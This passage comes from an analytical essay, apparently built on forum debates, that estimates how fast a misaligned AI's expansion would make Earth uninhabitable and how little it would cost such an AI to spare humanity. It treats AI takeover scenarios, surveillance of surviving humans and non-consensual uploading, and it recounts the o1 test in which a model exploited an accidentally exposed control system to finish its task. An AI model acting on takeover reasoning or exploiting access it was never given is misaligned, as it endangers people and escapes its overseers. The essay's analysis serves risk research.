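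This limit also affects the faster timetable for waste heat. Binder's 16-day figure is for ground solar, which would run out of land before industry produced enough heat to warm the planet by 12 °C. To keep growing, the AI would have to switch to nuclear or space-based power. Binder expects fission to grow more slowly because the plants are large and slow to build, and fusion to grow more slowly still. Eight months is therefore close to the shortest time in which waste heat could make much of Earth uninhabitable. An AI that kept to ground solar could starve people sooner, after about 134 days at the same rate of growth.

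Burning fossil fuels also releases heat, but the carbon dioxide it emits warms Earth much more. By Balbi and Lingam's figures, the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, while all of humanity's energy use directly adds about 0.04 watts per square metre. Binder expects climate change to limit fossil-fuelled growth before the fuel runs out. He puts known reserves of fossil carbon at about a trillion tonnes, and less certain deposits at 7.5 trillion tonnes or more.

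People now burn roughly 10 billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year. If that amount doubled every year, industry would use up the known reserves in about six years and the larger deposits in nine. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates about 1.65 °C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon, so burning the known reserves would make the climate considerably worse without making Earth uninhabitable. Burning 7.5 trillion tonnes would warm Earth by about 12 °C if the same proportion held at that scale, which is uncertain. The AI would have reason to use fossil fuel early on, since present-day industry can expand faster with oil and gas than with solar panels.

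### Burning the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares supports the idea of burning the biosphere for fuel by recalling that a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from sunlight in a day. He adds that he has not checked this figure for years.

His figure is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in plants, and burning them all would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. Spread over the land, that is about 150 million joules per square metre, nearly nine times the 17 million or so that a sunny place receives from sunlight in a day. If the energy is spread over the oceans too, it is between two and three times a day's sunlight.

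Burning the whole biosphere would supply humanity's current energy use for about 39 years, so it could be useful to an AI whose industry was still small. But the known fossil reserves contain almost twice as much carbon, and the AI could burn them without first harvesting every forest. At that stage it would also be short of factories and robots, which extra fuel would not provide. Once industry had grown to 6 petawatts, burning the biosphere would power it for about six weeks, and the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

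Even if burning the biosphere brought the AI's launches forward by a month, the AI would gain only about a quarter of a galaxy on average.

### Losing the Sun

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Machines use a tenth of the available power to throw material into space and the rest to process it. Half the material is suitable for solar collectors, which take five years to make and move into orbit. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can dig faster. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

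Earth would still have nearly all its sunlight at that point, because collectors take five years to make and place, and most of the material would not yet be in position. The power needed for the digging confirms this. Lifting the whole of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth of the available power went to this work over the last four years, the collectors would have to average about 1.4 × 10²³ watts, roughly a thousandth of the finished swarm's output. Earth would lose most of its light between about year 32 and year 36.

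The digging might take much longer than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a post on a personal blog, points out that so much power would melt the machinery. To keep the surface at 2,000 kelvin, around the melting point of iron and many rocks, the AI would have to spread the work over more than 800 years. But it might not need to remove most of Mercury if it built much lighter collectors or used metal from asteroids. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses enough metal for a layer half a millimetre thick, but they suggest most of each collector could be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

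Whether Earth would freeze, as Soares expects, depends on where the swarm sends its heat. The collectors would have to get rid of the energy they absorb, and they would radiate most of it as infrared. If they did this evenly in all directions, Earth would receive almost as much energy as it does now, so it would be dark but might not be much colder. People who depended on farming would still starve, because plants cannot grow on infrared. Earth would freeze solid only if the swarm sent its heat in other directions.

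To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to let through the sunlight heading for Earth, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or less than one part in two billion. If the Sun were a single point, a gap covering that fraction of the swarm would be enough, as long as it moved with Earth. A permanent gap along Earth's entire orbit would be a ring covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm.

But the Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of its face reaches us. To avoid blocking any of that light, a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to leave a circular opening about 860,000 kilometres across, which is about one part in 73,000 of the swarm's area. A permanent ring-shaped gap of the same width would take up about 0.7 per cent. Most of the light that came through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with collectors further out.

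Collectors in ordinary orbits could not avoid the ring entirely, because anything orbiting the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice each time around. The AI could instead turn each collector edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun, so that it cast almost no shadow. Very light collectors might also be able to use the pressure of sunlight to hover in place.

A gap alone would not keep Earth habitable, because the planet would also receive infrared from the rest of the swarm. If the swarm turned a third of the light it caught into useful work and radiated the rest evenly as heat, Earth would receive about 1.7 times as much energy as it does now. By the same formula as for industrial heat, it would warm by about 39 °C, assuming it absorbed infrared and sunlight equally well. The AI would also have to point the swarm's radiators away from Earth.

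The AI could also build further from the Sun. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that life on Earth could survive only if the structure extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then it would warm the planet. A partial sphere at just over twice Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. Whether an AI would go to the trouble of using any of these designs depends on how much it cared about the people living here.

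### Which danger comes first

The table shows when each danger would arrive if the economy's power use kept doubling at a constant rate from 18 terawatts. It assumes that industry stays on Earth in the first three rows and that the swarm turns a third of the light it catches into useful power.

| Danger | If doubling every year | If doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover all the land | 8 years | 134 days |
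| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 11 years | 8 months |
| The oceans boil | 22 years | 14 months |
| The swarm catches 1 per cent of the Sun's light | 36 years | 19 months |
| The swarm catches all of it | 43 years | 22 months |

The first two would not both happen in full, since an economy that ran only on ground solar would produce little extra heat. An AI that burned fossil fuel while it grew could seriously damage the climate within six to nine years at the slower rate. Reaching full speed would add several years to the figures in the yearly column, and probably a larger proportion to those in the other column.

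These figures support Christiano's view that industrial by-products are a more important danger than the swarm. A swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would produce about 60 million times the power needed to make much of Earth too hot for people. People would have died decades before the sky began to darken, or about a year before at the faster rate, unless the AI had moved its industry into space early or put them in shelters.

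## How long sparing humans would hold up the expansion

An AI that wanted to keep people alive could scan their brains and run them as software, move them into shelters while it ruined the surface, or keep Earth habitable by doing most of its building in space. Any of these might delay its expansion. Afterwards, it would have to support the people for as long as they lived and stop them from interfering with its plans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argues that the initial delay is probably the main drawback for the AI.

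The table gives his estimates, using the yearly loss of 1.8 parts in 10 billion to convert between time and resources.

| Way of sparing people | Estimated delay | Parts per trillion of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them only as uploads | About 2 days | About 1 |
| Move them into shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Probably under 15, very likely under 180 |
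| Keep Earth habitable | Probably under a year, at most three years | Probably under 180, at most 550 |

Greenblatt estimated the loss of resources from uploading humans and the delay from the other options. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic and does not show how he arrived at the delays.

### Scanning people

To keep people as uploads, the AI would have to scan every brain in full detail before heat or hunger killed anyone. Nobody can do this today, but the AI could develop the scanners while its industry was growing. If each scan took an hour, about 170 million scanners working day and night could scan 8 billion people in two days. With 11 million scanners, it would take a month.

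In a comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says that scanning people and sheltering them would cause comparable delays, since the AI has to round everyone up in both cases. That is a smaller gap than the table shows. He was replying to a commenter who doubted that keeping people physically alive would take only about a thousand times the resources of storing them, because living people would need support over many generations. Greenblatt answered that those resources would matter little to a patient AI, which would lose far more from the delay at the start.

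An AI that scanned only willing people would still have to build shelters for everyone who refused. Offering uploads would therefore save it little time, whether or not people regard being scanned as survival.

### Moving people into shelters

A shelter would need air, water, cooling and its own food supply. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the power a human body uses at 100 watts. Crops turn roughly 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, so feeding one person from plants grown under lamps would take about 10 kilowatts. For 8 billion people, this comes to 80 terawatts, more than four times what humanity uses now. Cooling would take additional power. If the outside temperature averaged 87 °C, as it would once industrial heat matched incoming sunlight, even a perfect refrigerator would need 2.3 kilowatts per person to keep the inside at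 20 °C.

Today's economy could not supply the 80 terawatts the lamps would need, but a fast-growing one soon could, because its power use would pass that level after a little over two doublings. By the time waste heat had warmed the planet by 12 °C, industry would be using about 20,000 terawatts, and the lamps would take 0.4 per cent of that.

The AI would therefore lose less time if it built the shelters fairly late. If the shelters used up 1 per cent of its machines and materials, replacing that 1 per cent would take about a seventieth of the time its industry takes to double. That is about five days if industry doubles every year, or under six hours if it doubles every 16 days.

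Moving people into the shelters would probably take longer than replacing the materials. To finish within 30 days, the AI would have to move about 270 million people a day. With a shelter near every town, 540,000 buses could do this if each carried 50 people per trip and made ten trips a day. The hardest part might be finding people who lived in remote places or did not want to come.

The AI could start preparing well before the surface became dangerous. Industry could light the farms about eight doublings before the planet was 12 °C warmer. That would give the AI eight years if industry doubled every year, or four months if it doubled every 16 days. It would have about two fewer doublings if solar panels were taking over the farmland. An AI that used this time well might hardly need to pause, so Greenblatt's estimate of a delay of less than a month looks reasonable.

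An AI that wanted to take the whole planet apart would eventually have to move the shelters into space. Lifting 8 billion people out of Earth's gravity, with 100 tonnes of shelter each, would take at least 5 × 10²² joules. Industry running on 20,000 terawatts would use that much energy in a month. A Dyson swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would collect it in about an eightieth of a second, so the AI would do better to wait until it had built the swarm before moving the shelters. Greenblatt likewise suggests that the AI could improve the shelters as it gained resources.

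### Keeping Earth habitable

To keep the surface habitable, the AI would have to limit the heat its industry released on Earth, leave enough land and sea for food, and let sunlight through the swarm. Once it reached those limits, it would have to do all further building in space.

Greenblatt expects sparing humans to delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Christiano, replying under *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. A month's delay would lose about 15 parts per trillion. He called the question complicated because the answer depends on how quickly AI transforms the economy. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a much faster transformation than he does. He finds their view implausible, but thinks it would imply a delay of hours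 or days. A one-day delay would lose 0.5 parts per trillion, and a one-hour delay would lose 0.02.

A commenter under Greenblatt's post points out that an AI that cared as much about whales or chimpanzees as about humans would have a much harder task than sheltering people. There are vast numbers of animals, and they depend on one another in ways that would be hard to reproduce indoors. Greenblatt thinks it is natural for an AI to care more about what humans want, but he accepts the point. An AI that cared equally about other animals would probably have to preserve large parts of Earth's surface.

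Another commenter suspected that sparing Earth could delay the AI considerably. If it started on the Moon and then moved to Mercury, some delays would be harder to avoid than if it used material from Earth to start building a Dyson swarm at full speed. The commenter had not calculated the difference. Greenblatt replied that the AI could go "full steam ahead" on Earth and pause only to move people into shelters, so it would not have to start in space.

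However, the plan does not help an AI that wants to preserve the surface, because the plan ruins the surface once people are indoors. Greenblatt's limit of three years could be too low for that AI if it had to start in space with very little. If its first factories there had a thousandth of the capacity of its industry on Earth, they would need ten doublings to match that industry, which would take ten years at one doubling a year.

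But the AI could begin with much more. It could build on Earth until it reached the limit on heat, then send any further machines into space. If it kept its heat output to 1 per cent of incoming sunlight, used a tenth of its power for launches and wasted nine-tenths of that launch power, it could still lift nearly 9 billion tonnes a year out of Earth's gravity, more than four times the world's annual steel output.

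An AI would need to go into space whether or not it cared about people. Mercury, where Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm starts, is more than three months away by the most fuel-efficient direct route. Since either kind of AI would have to make that trip, the travel time is not part of the delay caused by sparing people.

### An example with a limit on heat

Nobody knows how fast industry could grow in space, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the AI limits its heat on Earth to 1 per cent of incoming sunlight, which would warm the planet by between 1 and 3 °C. After reaching that limit, it needs 16 more doublings, each of which would take 30 days on Earth but takes 60 days in space. The delay is

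16 × (60 − 30) = 480 days

The delay would be about a year and four months, and the AI would lose about 2 parts in 10 billion of the reachable resources because of it. This is longer than the delay Greenblatt thinks likely for preserving Earth, but well within his three-year limit.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Delay | Parts per trillion lost |
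|---|---|---|
| No change | 480 days | 240 |
| Limit heat to 0.5 per cent of sunlight | 510 days | 250 |
| Only 7 doublings needed | 210 days | 105 |
| Each doubling takes 33 days in space | 48 days | 24 |
| Each doubling takes 120 days in space | 3.9 years | 720 |
| Each doubling takes 1 day on Earth and 2 in space | 16 days | 8 |
| Each doubling takes 1 year on Earth and 2 in space | 16 years | 2,900 |

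A stricter limit on heat makes little difference to the delay, because halving the limit means only one more doubling has to happen in space. The doubling time matters most, since estimates for an automated economy range from days to about a year. If doubling takes about a year, the delay is more than five times Greenblatt's limit. The delay would then stay within three years only if each doubling in space took at most about 19 per cent longer than on Earth.

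If industry doubles at the fast end of the range, the AI could preserve Earth with a delay of about two weeks. Moving everyone into shelters might take at least as long, because faster industrial growth would not make people travel faster. The ranking of the options by delay therefore also depends on the doubling time. Christiano's figure of hours or days would make sense if industry could double within hours.

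Growth might be no slower in space than on Earth. A solar panel above the atmosphere that always faces the Sun receives nearly seven times as much energy, averaged over day and night, as one in a sunny place on the ground. A panel near Mercury receives several times more than that. But factories in space would have to radiate away all their heat, and many materials that are common on Earth are scarce on the Moon. If these differences cancelled out, there would be no delay in the example.

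The example also overstates how long an indifferent AI could stay on Earth. After 16 more doublings, its industry would produce about 650 times as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun. By the same formula as before, the surface would reach about 1,300 °C, hot enough to melt copper. The AI would have to move into space after perhaps seven doublings, when its industrial heat was close to incoming sunlight. From then on, it would grow no faster than an AI that had spared Earth. Sparing humans would therefore delay the expansion by 210 days, or by seven years if each doubling took a year on Earth and two in space.

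### Supporting people afterwards

Once people were safe, supporting them would take very few resources. Yudkowsky calculates that 8 billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth. Uploads would need even less. By Bostrom's figures, a computer built around one star could run 10²⁵ human minds, so 8 billion of them would use less than a trillionth of its capacity.

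One commenter under Greenblatt's post suggests that the AI could save even the resources needed to run uploads by storing the scans without running them. Greenblatt expects that an AI that had bothered to make uploads would run them if it had any motive to, because running some of them would take so few resources.

Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources. Ord's estimate of 17.5 billion reachable galaxies supports this. If each galaxy has about 100 billion stars, one star is around 6 × 10⁻²² of the total. A patient AI would lose the same share by delaying its expansion for a ten-thousandth of a second.

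Greenblatt's figure assumes that the AI gives humans the Sun to keep after a few decades. An AI that gave up the Sun immediately would lose the power for its launches and might have to wait years while it sent machines to another star. The figure also assumes that the AI does not prefer resources close to Earth.

During the launches, the AI would need to let through only the sunlight heading for Earth, less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. This would lengthen a six-hour launch by about a hundred-thousandth of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest launches, which take 11,400 years, would need under three extra minutes.

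A wasteful design could delay the expansion much longer. If the AI left a permanent ring-shaped gap covering 0.7 per cent of the swarm, and caught none of the light that passed through and missed Earth, the slowest launches would take about 80 years longer. The average probe would leave 40 years late, and the AI would lose about 7 parts in a billion of the reachable universe, more than ten times the loss from Greenblatt's three-year limit. An AI that cared even slightly about saving resources would put more collectors behind the gap.

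The same small shares can sound enormous in absolute terms. Another commenter estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second, and that a person living in minimal comfort would need 100 times their own weight in supplies and equipment. Keeping one person alive for a second would therefore use matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations, which the commenter equates to 3 billion years of work by all of today's computers. The commenter concludes that a misaligned AI would not keep people alive in their bodies. Yet supporting all 8 billion people would take only about one part in 100 billion of Earth's mass.

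### Guarding against a rival AI

The AI would also have to guard against surviving humans building a rival superintelligence, a risk Soares raises in *But why would the AI kill us?*. It could watch everyone closely enough to catch any attempt, even as people tried to defeat the surveillance, or make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they built. Soares expects either option to be harder than killing people.

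The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in a comment on the post that several AI guards could watch each person. He says the guards could also run people's habitats and control the technology inside them. He expects them to be copies of the security systems that the AI would already be using everywhere else. Even if each person's guards used a thousand times as much power as the person's body, all the guards together would need 800 terawatts, about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

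Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on security. He makes an exception for weaker AIs, because killing people might be their easiest way to win a conflict.

A patient AI would accept a month's delay to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But an inconvenience is usually much less serious than losing everything, so this does not show that Christiano is wrong.

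Some commenters under Soares's post doubt that an AI would need to kill anyone for its own security. One argues that it could destroy human technology instead, since 8 billion people with stone-age tools would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admits that this might kill most people anyway, because most depend on global supply chains. Another thinks a superintelligence should worry more about the successors it builds itself, which would be far more capable than anything humans could make. A third replies that it could have both problems.

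The AI would also find it easier to guard people as uploads or in shelters than on a habitable Earth. Uploads would run on computers it controlled, and it could keep materials for advanced chips out of the shelters, but on Earth it would have to watch a whole planet. A rival would be less dangerous once the AI's probes had left at close to the speed of light, because the rival's probes could not overtake them.

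## How much an AI would have to care about humans

A patient AI with no rivals would accept a delay if human survival were worth more to it than what it lost by waiting. Let *h* be the value it places on human survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything it could ever reach, and let *f* be the fractional loss. The AI waits if

*h* > *f*

If sparing people also raised the AI's chance of losing everything by *r*, the condition would be *h* > *f* + *r*. The table leaves out that risk and uses the yearly loss of 1.8 parts in 10 billion.

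| Share of everything the AI would give up for human survival | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | 2 days |
| One hundred-billionth | 20 days |
| One ten-billionth | 200 days |
| One billionth | 5.5 years |
| One millionth | 5,500 years |

An AI willing to give up a billionth would accept every delay that Greenblatt considers likely, including up to three years to keep Earth habitable. It would have to give up about three billionths to accept the 16-year delay in the example where industry doubled every year on Earth and every two years in space. Christiano gave a similar threshold in an exchange under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thought that an AI willing to give up only a trillionth might keep people just as stored brain scans, but that nobody would have to die at a billionth.

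An AI that cared enough about humans to wait a year might not do so. If it valued uploads as much as living people, it would scan everyone in about two days and then carry on expanding. It would spend a year keeping Earth habitable only if it valued people living on Earth more than uploads, by about 180 trillionths of the value it places on everything.

### Four kinds of AI

An AI that is indifferent to humans has an *h* of zero, so it would not give up even one star to spare them. If an average galaxy has 100 billion stars, every second of delay loses about 10,000 stars.

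Another AI might set aside a fixed share of its wealth for humans. If that share were one billionth, it would accept any delay shorter than five and a half years. It would make the same decision if the reachable universe contained a hundred times as many galaxies, because its budget for humans and its loss from the delay would grow by the same factor.

An AI could instead value each person at a fixed absolute amount. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. The commenter reasons that this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone, because 8 billion lives are worth more to it than the solar system, though less than the reachable universe.

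The numbers do not support that conclusion. On this scale, 8 billion lives are worth 8 million stars, while a month's delay loses about 27 billion stars, so the AI would wait at most 13 minutes to spare everyone. It would wait a month only if each life were worth more than three stars. But if the same AI could never leave the Milky Way, a month's delay would waste only about one star's worth of light, and it would wait. An AI that cares about people in this way becomes less willing to spare them as it discovers how much more it could gain by expanding.

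An AI whose wants are soon satisfied would lose very little by waiting. Suppose its satisfaction with *x* galaxies is *x* / (*x* + 1 million), so that a million galaxies leave it half satisfied and each further galaxy adds less. With 17.5 billion galaxies within reach, a month's delay would lower its satisfaction by less than one part in a quadrillion. That is about 17,000 times less than an AI that values every galaxy equally would lose, so a very faint concern for people would be enough for it to accept the delay rather than kill humanity.

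Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI would stay easily satisfied. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he points out that the laziest way to get something done may be to build a servant that isn't lazy, so an easygoing AI might create a successor that wants everything. He also thinks training is more likely to produce goals that cover the whole world than goals with built-in limits on space, time and effort, because goals without those limits are simpler. He adds that training an AI on increasingly hard problems teaches it to persist.

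His example of persistence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to restart the program with an instruction to print the text. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since the model stopped once it had what the task required.

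### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt's case for survival assumes that an AI that cares slightly about humans would devote a small, fixed share of its resources to them. One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calls this a fallacy. In the commenter's example, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits, and so never buy an apple if apples ranked tenth.

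The commenter concludes that an AI's slight concern for humans would make no difference unless the AI also had some other trait, such as a taste for variety or a tendency to value each extra galaxy less than the last.

Greenblatt replies that he is assuming neither. By slight caring, he means the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it had to choose. An AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, yet still give up the humans for one more galaxy. He would call that a slight preference and agrees that it would not save anyone. He also accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, even though they were using some of it first.

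The two agree on the condition *h* > *f*, since the shopper would buy an apple if it were worth more than the peaches it replaced. By accepting a month's delay, the AI would give up about a quarter of a galaxy. They disagree about whether a mind that cares a little about people would value them more than that.

Greenblatt argues from how people behave. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would take so little. The commenter accepts that caring in proportion to wealth describes some human behaviour well, but thinks it is a poor description of an AI trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Another commenter compares it to scope insensitivity, the human habit of reacting to a huge quantity much as we react to a small one, and argues that a mind that reasoned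 this way in general would be bad at a great many tasks.

An AI could correctly count the galaxies it would lose by delaying and still spare humans. It might set aside a fixed share of its resources for them. Christiano suggests thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents, each with some say over the resources. If one part in a billion of that economy cared about people, it could use its billionth of the resources for a delay, however much the other parts wanted galaxies. Alternatively, the AI might refuse to kill existing people, whatever it stood to gain. It is still unclear whether training produces minds like these, and both sides argue mainly from intuition.

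The commenter who compared peaches and apples also worries that an AI might fail to carry out a long plan. Suppose a model chooses somewhat at random, but more often picks the options it values more. It might choose to preserve Earth 10 per cent of the time if it could do so in one step. If preserving Earth took five steps, and the model could change its mind with the same odds at each one, it would succeed only once in 100,000 attempts. This applies to an AI that keeps reconsidering its choice, but one capable of building a Dyson swarm could presumably stick to a plan.

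### Competing wants

Even an AI that set aside some resources for minor aims might not use them for humans. A different commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that it could care about an almost endless list of things at least as much as it cares about humans. If an AI set aside a billionth of everything for such aims and split it evenly among a million of them, the humans' share would make up for what the AI lost in a delay of about three minutes.

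The number of aims competing for the AI's budget matters more here than the budget's total size. However, one delay could serve many of those aims. If the AI also wanted to save whales, old buildings or a sample of every beetle, a month's delay would help with all of them, and the AI could put all their shares of the budget toward it. The competition would come mostly from aims that had nothing to do with Earth.

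The same commenter also suggests that the AI might choose its favorite use for each block of resources separately, rather than set aside a share for humans. Humans could then get nothing, even if they ranked high every time, because something else always ranked first.

Someone else in the discussion agrees that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, because people feature so heavily in training data. But this commenter says the real choice is between a solar system with people in it and one more solar system full of computing hardware.

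Greenblatt answers by imagining the roles reversed: humans have kept control of the future and meet aliens who want to stay on their own planet and not have it turned into computers. He thinks humans probably would not do anything to them as bad as killing them. The commenter is less sure, and describes a planet of conscious beings whose accepted morality requires them to build a machine that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children. These beings would strongly object to anyone who stopped them, but the commenter expects that many humans would still demand intervention, by force if necessary.

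This example shows that human respect for other creatures' wishes has limits. But the humans in it would intervene to stop the children from being killed, so it gives little reason to think that they would kill the aliens to take their planet.

### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compares an AI to a billionaire. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of $170 billion, then the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77.18. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault would not send you $77.18 just because he could easily afford it.

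Even this overstates the loss to a patient AI. The Sun is a tiny part of what it could reach, so the sunlight matters far less than the delay. Scaled to Arnault's fortune, a month's delay would be like losing about $2.60, and a year's delay like losing $31.

Yudkowsky's point holds even if the AI would give up less by sparing humanity, because he is describing an AI with no interest in sparing it. He says that Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. Random generosity wouldn't help either. Arnault would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than that.

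Some people replied that an AI would love us as parents love their children. Yudkowsky considers this a separate argument that needs its own defence. He is arguing only against the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people.

The comparison is less useful for judging an AI that cares slightly. However kind Arnault is, he has to turn down nearly everyone who might ask him for $77, because giving that much to all 8 billion people would take more than three times his fortune. An AI would have only one humanity to spare, unless it had many other claims to consider. Rich people and societies also spend such small shares on many minor aims. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 and a billionth is $100,000, which is less than the budgets of many local animal shelters.

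### Whether slight kindness is likely

In the exchange under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respecting the wishes of weak creatures that already exist, and measures it by the share of resources a mind would devote to doing so. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth. People kill cows for a meaningful benefit, he says, but would not do so for an arbitrarily small one. He finds it striking that Soares and Yudkowsky are confident an AI would devote less than a trillionth, a million times below humanity, the only example anyone has.

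A single example can mislead, especially if we notice it only because it is our own. It would be a mistake, for instance, to predict that AIs will enjoy art because humans do. Christiano argues that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI would spare it.

He also sees no reason why training would remove such a small trait, since an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on weak creatures would do practically as well at everything else. The more jumbled an AI's wants are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind, so kindness has more opportunities to develop in AIs than it had in human evolution.

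As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's opposing argument is that human kindness resulted from a long series of accidents, none of which machine learning would repeat. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, understood other people by imagining themselves in their place, and adopted religions that taught them to be good.

Christiano thinks the length of the list weakens the argument. If ten separate causes each add some kindness, other minds are likely to have ten different causes, and extreme results become less likely when many causes combine. He concedes that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a real disadvantage in that training, the AI would eventually lose its kindness.

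Soares replies that even humans may not be kind in the required sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it. But if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, he would do that instead. He argues that even when a mind could help a weak creature with a millionth of its resources, it may spend them on a similar option that it likes better.

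He also thinks that there are many ways to care about a creature's wishes and that most of them end badly for the creature. An AI might grant every wish that people made, and only the most careful people would survive the results. A baby has preferences too, but satisfying them would not involve letting it grow up.

Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If people were trying to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the plan, they would try something else. Soares worries more about creatures who agree to every step and end up in a situation they would have rejected at the outset. Christiano thinks an AI with some respect for people's independence could avoid killing everyone without solving that problem.

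By the end, Soares was somewhat more inclined to expect an AI to keep existing people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. He still doubted that it would treat them well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in the same thread that an AI might start out kind and later reason its way to no longer being kind. He thinks a far more capable mind might, after careful thought, abandon concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preferences". He compares these concepts to the gods of earlier societies. Modern people disregard the spirits once thought to make plants grow because they no longer find spirits a useful way to describe the world, not out of cruelty. Habryka expects that, after enough reflection, he too might not give special weight to the creatures that happen to be alive now.

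Greenblatt replied that Habryka's view seems to imply that humans would wipe out humanity if they thought about it for long enough, which he finds implausible. Christiano likewise doubts that people would lose 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures by reflecting. Even if they lost 99 per cent, a kindness of one millionth would shrink to one hundred-millionth, which would still be enough to justify a delay of 55 years.

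Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be sure that AIs will have no kindness at all. How likely they are to have some is harder to estimate, because humans are still the only example. One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers respect for the wishes of existing creatures a very narrow target, and argues that if there were any reason to think an AI had a decent chance of having it, the alignment problem would be 90 per cent solved. Someone in the same discussion asks Greenblatt whether alignment wouldn't be fairly easy if AIs were likely to respect people's wishes a little, since developers would only have to make them care more.

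Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that an AI will care slightly about humans by default. Even then, aligning it might still be hard. An AI that gave people a billionth of the universe and kept the rest would be badly misaligned. To align it, developers would have to make its slight concern for people outweigh all its other motives, and they might not know how.

### Being kept in a form people would not choose

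An AI could care about humans without caring about the people now alive. An AI that valued human-like minds might build better examples of its own. Habryka suggests that a language model's ideal human might be something optimised for producing internet text. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that if any concern for humans survived in a misaligned AI, crude simulated people who constantly praised the AI would nearly always satisfy it.

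Such an AI might have a large *h* and still kill everyone. Its choice would depend on how much more it values the existing people than whatever could replace them. If it could later make new humans that it liked just as much, it would gain nothing extra from the survival of the present ones and would have no reason to wait for them.

Small motives could also be harmful. The writer who gave the peaches example argues that an AI that acts on faint preferences could have one for making Earth beautiful, law-abiding or economically productive in some way that kills the inhabitants. Greenblatt replies that the AI could do what it liked with the planet and still keep the people alive elsewhere. His reply works only if the AI wants people to survive as well as wanting to change the planet.

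Other AIs might keep people in a pleasant zoo, or upload them without asking because they would probably accept it eventually. Greenblatt thinks a kind AI would naturally avoid uploading people who regard it as death, since keeping them physically alive takes only a little longer. A commenter finds this too hopeful, arguing that preserving people exactly as they are is only one of the ways to be slightly nice.

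An AI might also spare some people and kill the rest. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Levin argues that this would require a "Goldilocks-level" preference. The AI would have to care enough to leave humanity alive, but too little to mind killing billions of people.

Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose an AI values everyone's survival at a billionth of everything and counts each life equally. A day's delay is worth it if it saves at least 4 million people. If the AI were moving 270 million people a day into shelters, as in the earlier 30-day example, it would stop only when the last few million were left, because they would be hard to find. An AI that valued everyone's survival at a trillionth would need to save 4 billion people a day to justify a delay, so it would not pause at all. At most levels of caring, therefore, an AI would save nearly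 everyone or abandon nearly everyone.

The range is much wider if the AI cares about humanity as a species, because it could preserve a few thousand people without noticeable delay and would gain little by rescuing the rest.

### Caring that leads to nothing

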